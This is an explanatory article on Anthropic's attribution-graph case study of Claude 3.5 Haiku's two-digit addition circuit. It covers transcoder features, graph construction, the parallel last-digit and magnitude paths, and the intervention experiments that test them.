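# How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers: the attribution-graph case study

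## How features and attribution graphs describe a model's computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "calc: 36+59=", it continues with "95". The procedure that produces this answer is encoded in the model's weights, which training adjusted until the model predicted text well, and no one designed it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures and describe them in terms people can follow. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic reported that the model finds the last digit of the sum along one path, estimates the sum's size along others, and combines the results.

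This account draws on parts of two companion papers, both dated March 27, 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and uses addition as a worked example. It presents the circuit for 36+59, experiments that suppress parts of that circuit, and an analysis of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a range of Haiku's behaviours, from rhyming to refusing harmful requests. Its section on addition briefly presents the circuit again, then examines how parts of it are used in other text: journal citations, a table of costs, astronomical records and a bracketed expression. It also compares the circuit with Haiku's reply when asked how it had reached 95.

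### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In "calc: 36+59=" the final token is "=", so any information the model uses to predict the answer has to reach that position.

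The model has two kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work within one position. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. A head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token, and then copies a transformed version of that information to the current position. Each MLP layer contains many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to that sum, and adds its output to the stream.

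A wiring diagram of a model's neurons would explain very little, even if every arrow in it were correct, because most neurons are polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron becomes active for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

### The cross-layer transcoder

The Anthropic team trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. It has far more units than the model has neurons, and a penalty during training keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token. These units are the features. Many respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or, in this case, a number ending in 9.

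Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, also produce features, but those features only re-describe a list of numbers that the model has already computed. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features represent steps in a computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

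Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activities of the features that read at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds one row of weights per feature, so the product gives each feature a single number, its preactivation. JumpReLU passes that number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from every feature that reads at that layer or an earlier one:

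$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder matrix, which holds what each feature of layer $\ell'$ writes at layer $\ell$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus the penalty on active features.

The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. About 235 of them, or roughly one in 128,000, are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error, averaged across layers, is 21.7%, so by that measure it fails to capture about a fifth of what the MLP layers do. The same team's CLT for a small 18-layer research model had a lower error, about 11.5%, with 10 million features.

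Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) let features write to many layers because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer to keep it prominent, and a transcoder confined to one layer needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this chain into features at the first layer, which is much easier to read. But collapsing steps this way also means that the CLT can have a different causal structure from the model it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the Copenhagen case as a possible example, because the single-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the CLT version hides this.

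### Building the graph for one prompt

One could now replace the MLP layers with the CLT and study the resulting model. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a test set. They had excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. A 50% match is impressive after such a large change, but it is not good enough to explain a particular answer, because small errors at one layer grow at the next.

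So the researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its internal activity. They then fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale before each layer uses it. Finally, wherever the CLT's prediction of an MLP output is off, they add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original's internal activity and output.

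The freezing keeps the arithmetic simple. With patterns and denominators fixed, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The influence of one feature on another is then a plain number. The attribution graph is a diagram of those numbers. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

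$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

or the source's activity times the weight of the connection. Part of that weight is the same on every prompt: it measures how well what $s$ writes to the stream lines up with what $t$ reads from it, and it goes by the name of virtual weight. The rest runs through attention heads and depends on the frozen patterns. That part matters for addition, since information about 36 and 59 has to travel from their positions to the "=".

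Add up all the edges that arrive at a feature and the total is its preactivation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature with a threshold of 3 receives these inputs:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature for "first number ends in 6" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature for "second number ends in 9" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Some unrelated feature | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
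| Error node | n/a | n/a | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.7 |

The total exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activity is 3.7. The total would be 1.7 without the first contribution and 1.9 without the second. In either case the feature would stay at zero, so it needs both digits to activate. A researcher can trace the 2.0 and the 1.8 further back, through the edges into the features that contribute them. The 0.4 can't be traced further because it comes from an error node, and error nodes have no incoming edges.

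*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced an earlier version of this procedure for ordinary transcoders. It extends paths through the model one step at a time and keeps only those with the highest attributions. Ameisen and colleagues extended the procedure to cross-layer features, added error nodes, and changed how the graph is pruned.

It needs a lot of cutting. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. The pruning step takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, direct or not, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If a feature supplies half of another feature's input, and that one supplies 0.4 of the output's, the path between them is worth 0.2. In matrix form, with $A$ now standing for the rescaled edges,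 the total over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default settings keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, since they chose them by hand to get graphs a person could manage.

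The last step is also manual. Many surviving features do nearly the same thing on a given prompt, so researchers merge them into supernodes, the labelled boxes in the published diagrams. In one of the paper's other examples, a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters there, so the three become one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered the groupings they needed, and they call the manual grouping somewhat subjective. People also write the labels, based on the text on which a feature is active. For addition, a plot of the feature's activity over every possible sum greatly reduces the guesswork.

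The published diagrams are even more selective. In addition prompts, many features appear to indicate only that the text involves mathematics, and others only raise the score of numbers in general. Haiku could not answer without these features, but the diagrams omit them because they do not affect which number Haiku outputs. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining boxes account for.

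### What the graph leaves out

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it cannot explain them. A graph can show that information about the 59 reached the "=" and what happened to it there, but not why the attention heads at "=" drew on the 59. For some prompts, this is the main thing to explain. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the later one, but not that attention goes to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The companion papers mostly cover cases where attention is not the main thing to explain. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which both appeared, introduced a way to decompose attention as well.

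Error nodes leave a different kind of gap, because they add up to the right correction but no one can say what is in them. They usually take up part of the graph. When Haiku refused a request for malware typed in scrambled capitals, they took up almost all of it, and the source of the refusal could not be traced. The graph also leaves out features that stay at zero, even when something suppressed them and that suppression decides the answer.

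The error nodes guarantee that the substitute's output matches Haiku's, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Testing that requires disturbing both and checking whether they still agree. In tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of features in both the model and its substitute and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku that has to be tested by intervening on Haiku itself.

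Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is difficult to quantify precisely, and the estimate is the judgement of the people who built the tool. They also say that the cases they published are successes, and that even in these the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Addition is one of the successes, so the clarity of its circuit is not typical.

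### Who can check the work

Outsiders cannot rerun the study on Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library and a hosted interface for drawing attribution graphs, which the company released in May 2025. These tools serve models whose weights are already public, such as Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, and the release did not include Haiku's weights or its transcoder. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists February 19, 2026 as Haiku's retirement date on the company's own platforms, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists June 19, 2026 for Amazon's. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Ordinary access would not have helped much, since it returns text and not the internal activity that a graph requires.

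*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied the same algorithm to the open Qwen-3 models, where a graph takes between a few seconds and a minute or two, depending on the model's size. Training a new CLT takes much longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a CLT with 2 million features on the smallest Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers can therefore test whether open models add the way Haiku did.

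## The circuit for 36+59, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues picked small-number addition because it is one of the simplest things that most language models and most adults do competently. They included the prefix in "calc: 36+59=" because the 18-layer research model adds much better with it. Haiku does not need the prefix, but the team wanted to compare the two models on the same text. Both models use similar families of features for addition, but Haiku's are more precise, so the paper's main diagram shows Haiku's circuit.

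Haiku has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so "36", "59" and "95" are one token each. It therefore has to recover the digits 3 and 6 from what it has learned about the token "36". It also has to compute both digits of 95 in a single pass through its layers, whereas a person with a pencil can write down the 5 and then work out the 9.

### Reading an operand plot

To find out what a feature does in addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded the feature's activity at the "=" token. They drew the results as an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid with one square for each pair of operands (the two numbers being added).

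The pattern on the grid shows what the feature responds to. If only one operand matters, the active squares form horizontal or vertical stripes. These are add features, such as "add something ending in 9". If only the total matters, the active squares form diagonals, because a+b stays the same when one number goes up and the other goes down by the same amount. These are sum features, such as "the sum ends in 5". The third important group, lookup-table features, requires the first operand to meet one condition and the second to meet another. Their plots show a spot, a smear or a regular grid of points.

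Without these plots, the groups are easy to confuse. In ordinary text, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 is usually followed by a number ending in 5, and so is a feature for any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook one for the other when they had only text examples. On the grid, the two are easy to tell apart. An ideal "sum ends in 5" feature would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 squares, along diagonals, while an ideal "6 and 9" feature would be active on only 200 of those, spaced at regular intervals.

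The researchers also plotted how strongly each feature directly raises or lowers the score of each possible output number. For features active on the operands, they plotted how strongly each number token excites the feature. In the labels, an underscore stands for any digits before the ones shown, so _6 means any number ending in 6. The label ~36 means any number near 36.

The boxes in the diagram for 36+59 are these:

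| Stage | Last digit | Rough size | Exact value or last two digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features of the first number | _6 | ~30 | 36 |
| Features of the second number | _9 | ~59 | 59 |
| Add features | add _9 | add ~57 | |
| Lookup-table features | _6 + _9 | ~36 + ~60, ~40 + ~50 | |
| Sum features | sum = _5 | sum ~92 | sum = _95 |
| Output | | | 95 |

### From the two numbers to the equals sign

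At the tokens "36" and "59", Haiku activates features for each number's last digit, exact value and rough size. The last-digit features respond to more than written digits. The _6 feature is active on many tokens that end in 6, and also on "six" and "June", the sixth month.

The model already has a feature for exactly 36, but representing "ends in 6" and "near 30" separately allows later parts of the circuit to be reused for other sums. For example, a feature that combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" is useful for 16+29 and 76+89 as well as 36+59, whereas one that combined exactly 36 with exactly 59 would be useful only for that sum.

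The addition cannot start at the "36" token, because information in the model only flows forward and 59 has not appeared yet. Most of the computation happens at the "=" token, after attention heads copy information there from the positions of both numbers.

The first features to use this information are add _9 and add ~57. Both describe the second number, and the diagram has no matching boxes for the first. Ameisen and colleagues call them "add function" features, a name that treats 59 as an operation the circuit applies to 36. According to the diagram's labels, the lookup-table features in the next stage take input from the add features and also, through attention, from the original numbers, which is how the properties of 36 reach them.

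### The last digit

The ones-digit path is the chain of features that determines the answer's last digit. It runs from the `_9` features on "59" to `add _9`, then to the lookup-table feature `_6 + _9`, and then to `sum = _5`.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the start of this chain as "left operand ends in a 9", but in 36+59 the number that ends in 9 is on the right, and the first number's last-digit feature in the diagram is _6. "Left" is probably a slip. It doesn't affect the mechanism, because the lookup-table feature responds to a 6 and a 9 in either order. Some add features also respond to a property of either operand.

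The _6 + _9 feature becomes active only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, like the feature in the previous section's invented example, which also needs two conditions to hold. The circuit needs this intermediate step because a feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so a general "sum ends in 5" feature can't work directly from the two separate digits.

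By the time sum = _5 is active, this path contains no information about the tens. It would give the same result for 16+29, which is 45, and for 76+89, which is 165. It also contains no information about which digits produced the 5, since 1 and 4 lead to sum = _5 just as 6 and 9 do.

### The size of the sum

The magnitude path estimates how large the answer is. Its clearest chain runs from "add ~57" to the lookup-table feature "~36 + ~60" and then to "sum ~92".

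Each label marks only the approximate centre of the fuzzy band of numbers to which a feature responds, so the labels do not add up as exact numbers. The second operand is 59, but one box is labelled 57 and the next 60. Adding 36 and 60 would give 96, but the next box is labelled 92, and the true answer is 95. A feature centred on 57 can still respond to 59, and one centred on 92 can respond to 95. Among the features that Ameisen and colleagues examined, the bands were 2 to 50 numbers wide. The circuit has learned connections between the bands rather than adding their centres, so a first number near 36 and a second near 60 lead to a total in the low-to-mid 90s.

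The magnitude side has a second, less precise lookup-table feature, ~40 + ~50. It activates even though neither 36 nor 59 is especially close to its centres, and it also contributes to the estimate of the sum.

This second feature explains why the two papers count different numbers of paths. Ameisen and colleagues draw three: one for the last digit and two that estimate the size, one with moderate precision and one with low precision. Lindsey and colleagues describe two, a precise one for the last digit and a rough one for the size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of both papers, also describes two. All three describe the same circuit, but the two-path descriptions combine the two size estimates.

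The papers also use "low-precision" differently. Lindsey and colleagues apply it to the chain through ~36 + ~60, while Ameisen and colleagues call that same feature medium-precision and reserve "low" for less precise ones such as ~40 + ~50. Both are imprecise compared with an exact last digit. The line between medium and low is not sharp, because precision varies among the features within a single box. It is simplest to think of one magnitude path with a finer and a coarser branch, both of which feed the estimate that the sum is near 92.

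### How the two results combine

At the "=" token, Haiku now has two partial descriptions of the answer, that it ends in 5 and that it is near 92. Both contribute to the feature sum = _95 and to the score of the output token "95".

The underscore in _95 means that the feature responds to the last two digits of the sum, so it should be active for 195 as well as 95. Of the 10,000 sums, 96 make 95 and four make 195, such as 97+98. The feature also raises the scores of other numbers that end in 95, which is why the researchers checked its effects on outputs up to 999. Something else has to rule out 195, and even a rough estimate of the sum's size is enough to do that.

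Ameisen and colleagues say that the paths "constructively interfere", a term from wave physics. Here it means that the paths' contributions to each output's score add together, so the output that both paths support ends up ahead. As an example with invented scores, suppose the size estimate adds 5 points to the score of 92 and half a point less for each whole number away from 92, down to zero, while the ones-digit path adds 4 points to every number ending in 5.

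| Candidate | From the size estimate | From the last digit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 91 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 92 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 94 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 95 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 105 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The size estimate alone would favour 92, and the last digit alone fits 85, 95 and 105 equally well, but together they favour 95. A language model converts scores into probabilities by raising the number e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, so a lead of 2 points makes 95 about seven times as likely as 85.

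The relative size of the two contributions also matters. If the last digit added only 1 point, 95 would total 4.5 and rank below 92.

This combination happens gradually in Haiku. The _6 + _9 feature raises the scores of numbers ending in 5 both directly and through sum = _5, and the low-precision features directly raise the scores of numbers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that, as far as their transcoder can show, the model relies on several partial rules of thumb rather than one procedure that produces a single confident result.

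### Why an estimate can replace the carry

Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 by starting on the right. Six plus nine is 15, so they write down the 5 and carry the 1. Then 3 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 9, so the answer is 95. Without the carry they would get 85, which ends in the same digit but is ten too low.

A good enough estimate can lead to the same decision, because any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum is from 88 to 97 and ends in 5, it can only be 95.

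If the estimate is a single number, the rule is to choose the closest number with the right last digit. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so it gives the right answer. An estimate of 89 is closer to 85, so the answer would be wrong by ten.

A wider window can leave more than one candidate. Suppose Haiku represented the size of the two numbers only by their tens digits, 3 and 5. The sum could then be anything from 80 (30+50) to 98 (39+59), and two of the 19 numbers in that window, 85 and 95, end in 5. Both are possible, since 36+59 is 95 and 31+54 is 85. The answers differ by ten because 6+9 produces a carry and 1+4 does not. Once the ones-digit path has reached sum = _5, it no longer distinguishes these cases. The magnitude path can, provided that it represents more than the tens digits.

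How much more it needs can be worked out. If the first number could be any of $w_1$ consecutive values and the second any of $w_2$, the number of possible sums is

$$w_1 + w_2 - 1$$

If only the two tens digits are known, there are 10 + 10 − 1, or 19, possible sums. To guarantee a single candidate for every last digit, there must be 10 or fewer. Suppose instead that the first number is between 34 and 38 and the second is between 57 and 61. Each has five possible values, so there are nine possible sums, from 91 to 99, and only 95 ends in 5. An estimate this precise in effect already includes the carry, because it takes account of whether each number is near the top or the bottom of its ten.

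Haiku could get a fairly precise estimate by combining features that are each less precise than the estimate itself. If one feature is active for sums from 80 to 98 and another for sums from 92 to 110, both are active only for sums from 92 to 98. Each feature covers 19 numbers, but the overlap covers seven. The magnitude path may have two branches partly for this reason.

The windows above illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of Haiku. Its features fade out towards the edges of their bands, so there is no exact point where a number stops being a candidate. The diagram does support the general arrangement, in which a size estimate and a last digit jointly select the answer. The results of suppressing parts of the circuit largely agree with that arrangement.

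The 18-layer model's addition features are less precise than Haiku's, and it gets 98.6% of the 10,000 sums right, while Haiku gets all of them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that its lower accuracy may reflect this lower precision. If the window explanation is right, many of the smaller model's wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, because it would get the last digit right but the rough size of the sum wrong. Sorting its errors by size would be an easy way to check this.

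### How this differs from carrying the 1

The written method has to go in order because the tens digit depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry. Haiku's circuit works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. This suits a model with a fixed number of layers and no place to write down intermediate results before it answers.

The two methods also produce the tens digit differently. The written method gets it from an exact sum, 3+5+1, but no box in the diagram adds 3 and 5. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate of the whole sum, and it becomes definite only when the last digit rules out the other nearby numbers. This is more like rounding than carrying, as when someone thinks "about 36 plus about 60, so somewhere in the nineties, and it has to end in 5." When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got its answer, however, its reply described carrying the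 1.

Haiku may still represent the carry, even though the simplified diagram has no box for one, because the diagram leaves out a large part of the model's computation. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always produces a carry, so the _6 + _9 feature signals a carry whenever it is active. Later features could in principle use that signal, alongside the size estimate, to raise the tens digit by one.

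A dedicated carry feature would be easy to recognize on an operand plot. It would be active only for the 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits that add up to 10 or more, so its plot would show the same triangle in every ten-by-ten block of the grid. Ameisen and colleagues do not include this type of feature among those they describe, although they do include a miscellaneous group with irregular plots and less influence on the output. The evidence therefore favours a circuit that mostly works without an explicit carry, but it is weaker evidence that Haiku has no carry signal anywhere.

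### Which parts are memorized

Haiku's perfect score doesn't rule out that it memorized every two-digit sum. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, counting each order separately, and a large model trained on a lot of text might have room for them. Anthropic describes complete memorization and the written method as the two obvious guesses about how the model adds, and presents the circuit as evidence against both.

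Part of the circuit does look like memorization, though on a much smaller scale. The _6 + _9 feature resembles one entry in the one-digit addition table that children learn by heart, and Lindsey and colleagues say Haiku, like many people, has memorized that table. A complete table has 100 entries, or 55 if pairs such as 6+9 and 9+6 share one. The closest match is the step from _6 + _9 to sum = _5, but that step passes on only the 5, whereas a child remembers the full sum, 15.

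The magnitude path contains lookup-table features too, and these are also memorized in a sense, because training has stored the fact that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is in the nineties. Unlike the entries in an addition table learned at school, these entries are approximate and overlap, and a single sum can activate several of them at once. The entry for ~36 + ~60 also covers many sums other than 36+59, including some whose answers end in other digits, so it can't help find an exact answer unless something else supplies the last digit.

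The diagram has exact-value features for 36 and for 59, but every box that combines the two numbers responds to a whole family of sums. Haiku gets to 95 because that is where the families overlap. This final combination is the step least like a table lookup, since storing the answer directly would require a feature specific to the pair 36 and 59, and the diagram has none.

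## What happened when parts of the circuit were suppressed

The diagram for 36+59 describes a substitute for Haiku, so it could be wrong about Haiku itself. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of one supernode (one box in the diagram) at a time while Haiku processed "calc: 36+59=". They measured how active the later supernodes were and which number Haiku gave. If the diagram is right, changing one supernode should affect the supernodes its arrows lead to but not the others.

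*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features manipulated in these tests belong to the transcoder, while the effect is observed in Haiku's output. A successful test therefore shows that a pattern of activity the transcoder picks out affects Haiku's output in the expected way, but not that Haiku's own computation divides into the same units.

### How to reverse a feature

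Haiku has no transcoder features inside it to switch off, so the researchers change what a feature would write to Haiku's residual stream. Suppose a feature has activity $a$ and writes $d^{\ell}$ per unit of activity at layer $\ell$. Multiplying its activity by a factor $M$ amounts to changing Haiku's MLP output at that layer from $y^{\ell}$ to

$$y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a\,d^{\ell}$$

With $M = 0$, the feature's contribution disappears. For 36+59, the researchers used $M = -1$, which reverses the contribution without changing its size, and applied it to every feature in a supernode at once.

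A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so changing it risks double counting. A change at layer 2 can alter what Haiku's own MLP computes at layer 3, and the feature's separate contribution to layer 3 may already include that effect. The researchers avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them at those values up to a chosen intervention layer, and let the later MLP layers respond normally.

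In every experiment, attention patterns stay fixed at their values from the undisturbed run, so the results leave out any effect that reversing a feature would have on which tokens the attention heads at "=" attend to.

### Why zero is not enough

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set the features to negative values to change the output meaningfully, although setting them to zero would be a more natural way to remove them. They suspect that their interventions only partly capture the mechanisms, even when the features play the expected roles.

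An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a lookup-table feature has a threshold of 3 and a total input of 3.7. Of that input, 2.0 comes from information that the first number ends in 6, with 0.6 arriving through the _6 supernode and 1.4 through error nodes. Setting the supernode to zero leaves 3.1, so the feature stays active. Reversing the supernode leaves 2.5, so the feature switches off, as it would if all the information about the 6 were gone.

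The drawback is that reversal does more than remove information. A transcoder feature's activity is always zero or positive, so −1 times the original value never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's activity outside its natural range. This can be harmless, but in some of the paper's synthetic examples it activated hidden pathways and still produced the behaviour the hypothesis predicted. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc".

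### Reversing the last digits: 98 and 91

When the researchers reversed _6, the ones-digit path shut down. The intervention suppressed the lookup-table feature _6 + _9 and the sum features sum = _5 and sum = _95. The magnitude path, including sum ~92, stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98.

That answer keeps the tens digit of 95 and ends in 8, the last digit of 9+9, as if the second number's 9 had also replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, reversing _9 should give 92, which ends in the last digit of 6+6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn readers not to take "such numerology" too seriously. One match in two attempts is weak evidence. If both last digits had been random, the chance of at least one match would have been 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

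Haiku's confidence in 98 suggests that something supplied a new last digit, because with only a size estimate left, several numbers in the nineties should have had similar scores. One candidate is a lookup-table feature for two numbers that both end in 9. Haiku has such a feature, and substituting it for _6 + _9 in a journal citation changes the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. If reversing _6 activates this feature, that would provide a mechanism for the 9+9 reading. The diagram can't show whether this happens, because it includes only features that were active in the undisturbed run.

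The tens digits are easier to explain if, as the previous section suggested, Haiku in effect picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its size estimate. It would then pick 98 over 88 only if the estimate were above 93, and 91 over 101 only if it were below 96. Both answers therefore fit an estimate between 93 and 96, assuming the reversals didn't change it. This range is compatible with the label "sum ~92", which marks only the centre of a band.

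### Reversing the size features

Reversing the size features of either number, ~30 or ~59, had the opposite effect. It suppressed the low-precision lookup-table features and the sum features that depend on them, but did not affect the ones-digit path. If the account in the previous section is right, the model's answer should then still end in 5 but could be off by ten or more.

Disturbing Haiku's last-digit path spares the size estimate, and disturbing the size path spares the last digit. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one brain injury impairs a patient's speech but not their reading, and another patient's injury does the reverse, speech and reading probably depend on partly separate systems. The first case alone would be less convincing, because speech might just be easier to disrupt. Since Haiku shows both effects, the results can't be explained by one path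 simply being more fragile than the other.

This inference could be wrong, since a system without fully separate parts might produce the same pattern. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* examines the inference by damaging small networks trained on two tasks. In Haiku's case, the researchers could observe activity inside the model as well as its answers, which supports the explanation of separate paths better than the answers alone would. The paths are separate only in the earlier part of the circuit, before they meet at sum = _95.

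### Reversing the later features

Reversing the lookup-table feature _6 + _9 spread Haiku's answer over a range of about 5, roughly what an estimate of the sum's size should produce without information about the last digit. If we remove the 4 points for ending in 5 from the previous section's invented scores, 92 is only half a point ahead of 91 and 93, which makes it about 1.6 times as likely as either.

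The width of the spread is the most direct evidence in these experiments of how precise the magnitude path is. A last digit can single out one number among ten consecutive candidates, and a range of 5 is well within that limit. The measurement isn't clean, however, because reversing _6 + _9 also lowers the scores of numbers ending in 5.

Reversing sum = _95 spread the answer over a wider band, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest may come from the sum ~92 features. This result is harder to interpret because the earlier feature sum = _5 should still raise the scores of numbers that end in 5, while the reversed feature directly lowers the score of 95, the number both paths support.

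The two widths are also hard to compare because a factor of −1 can be a strong intervention for one supernode and a weak one for another, so the wider band could partly reflect a stronger intervention. In an experiment on an acronym prompt, one supernode in the circuit had a single feature and another had six. The single-feature supernode had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a visible effect at −5.

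### Which results could have gone the other way

Some of the agreement between the diagram and the experiments was guaranteed. The experiments hold attention patterns and MLP outputs fixed up to the intervention layer, so a change to one feature reaches a later feature through the same additions and multiplications that the graph uses. If the graph has a positive arrow from _9 to add _9, reversing _9 is almost certain to weaken add _9. The informative results are the effects further along, on the lookup-table feature, on sum = _5 and on the answer.

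Lindsey and colleagues warn that the predictions can fail after the intervention layer, because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect or because a chain of several steps may exist in the substitute model but not in Haiku. They therefore give the most weight to changes in Haiku's output, which these artefacts do not affect. By that standard, the best evidence for the circuit is that reversing a last digit changed the answer's last digit and kept its tens digit. The output of 91 shows that the simple account can correctly predict which digit changes without predicting the exact number.

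The choice of layers also favours the diagram. The researchers typically tried several layer ranges for each supernode and kept the one with the largest effect. They tried several because a range that extends too far includes the features that ought to respond, and constrained patching stops any response from having further effects. But choosing the largest effect after seeing the results makes the circuit look more responsive than a range chosen in advance would. Lindsey and colleagues did fix their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not change them to fit the results.

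Grouping features into supernodes is another limitation. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually change a whole supernode and check only whether later activity goes up or down, even though a graph in principle predicts how much every feature affects every other at each layer. A supernode may also contain features with opposing effects on the output, and these effects would partly cancel when researchers reverse the features together.

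In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units automatically rather than by hand. Their method measures which input tokens drive each unit and which outputs it raises or lowers, then groups units that match on both. In an appendix, they apply it to addition in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In a test on 18+24, they set the activity of groups to zero or doubled it, neither of which requires negative activity.

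None of the suppression experiments tests whether the boxes are enough to produce the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, run that kind of test on circuits made of Llama's own neurons, which avoids the transcoder's errors altogether. They keep a circuit active, set everything outside it to its average activity, and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

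Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. On subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1. The published boxes for 36+59 would almost certainly score badly, because they leave out the general features for mathematics and numbers.

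### How well the graphs predict interventions in general

One addition prompt can't show how reliable attribution graphs are, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. In one, they took the graphs for 20 prompts, set each feature to zero in turn, and measured how much each later feature changed. The sizes of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects by size in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that its ranking was unrelated to the actual one.

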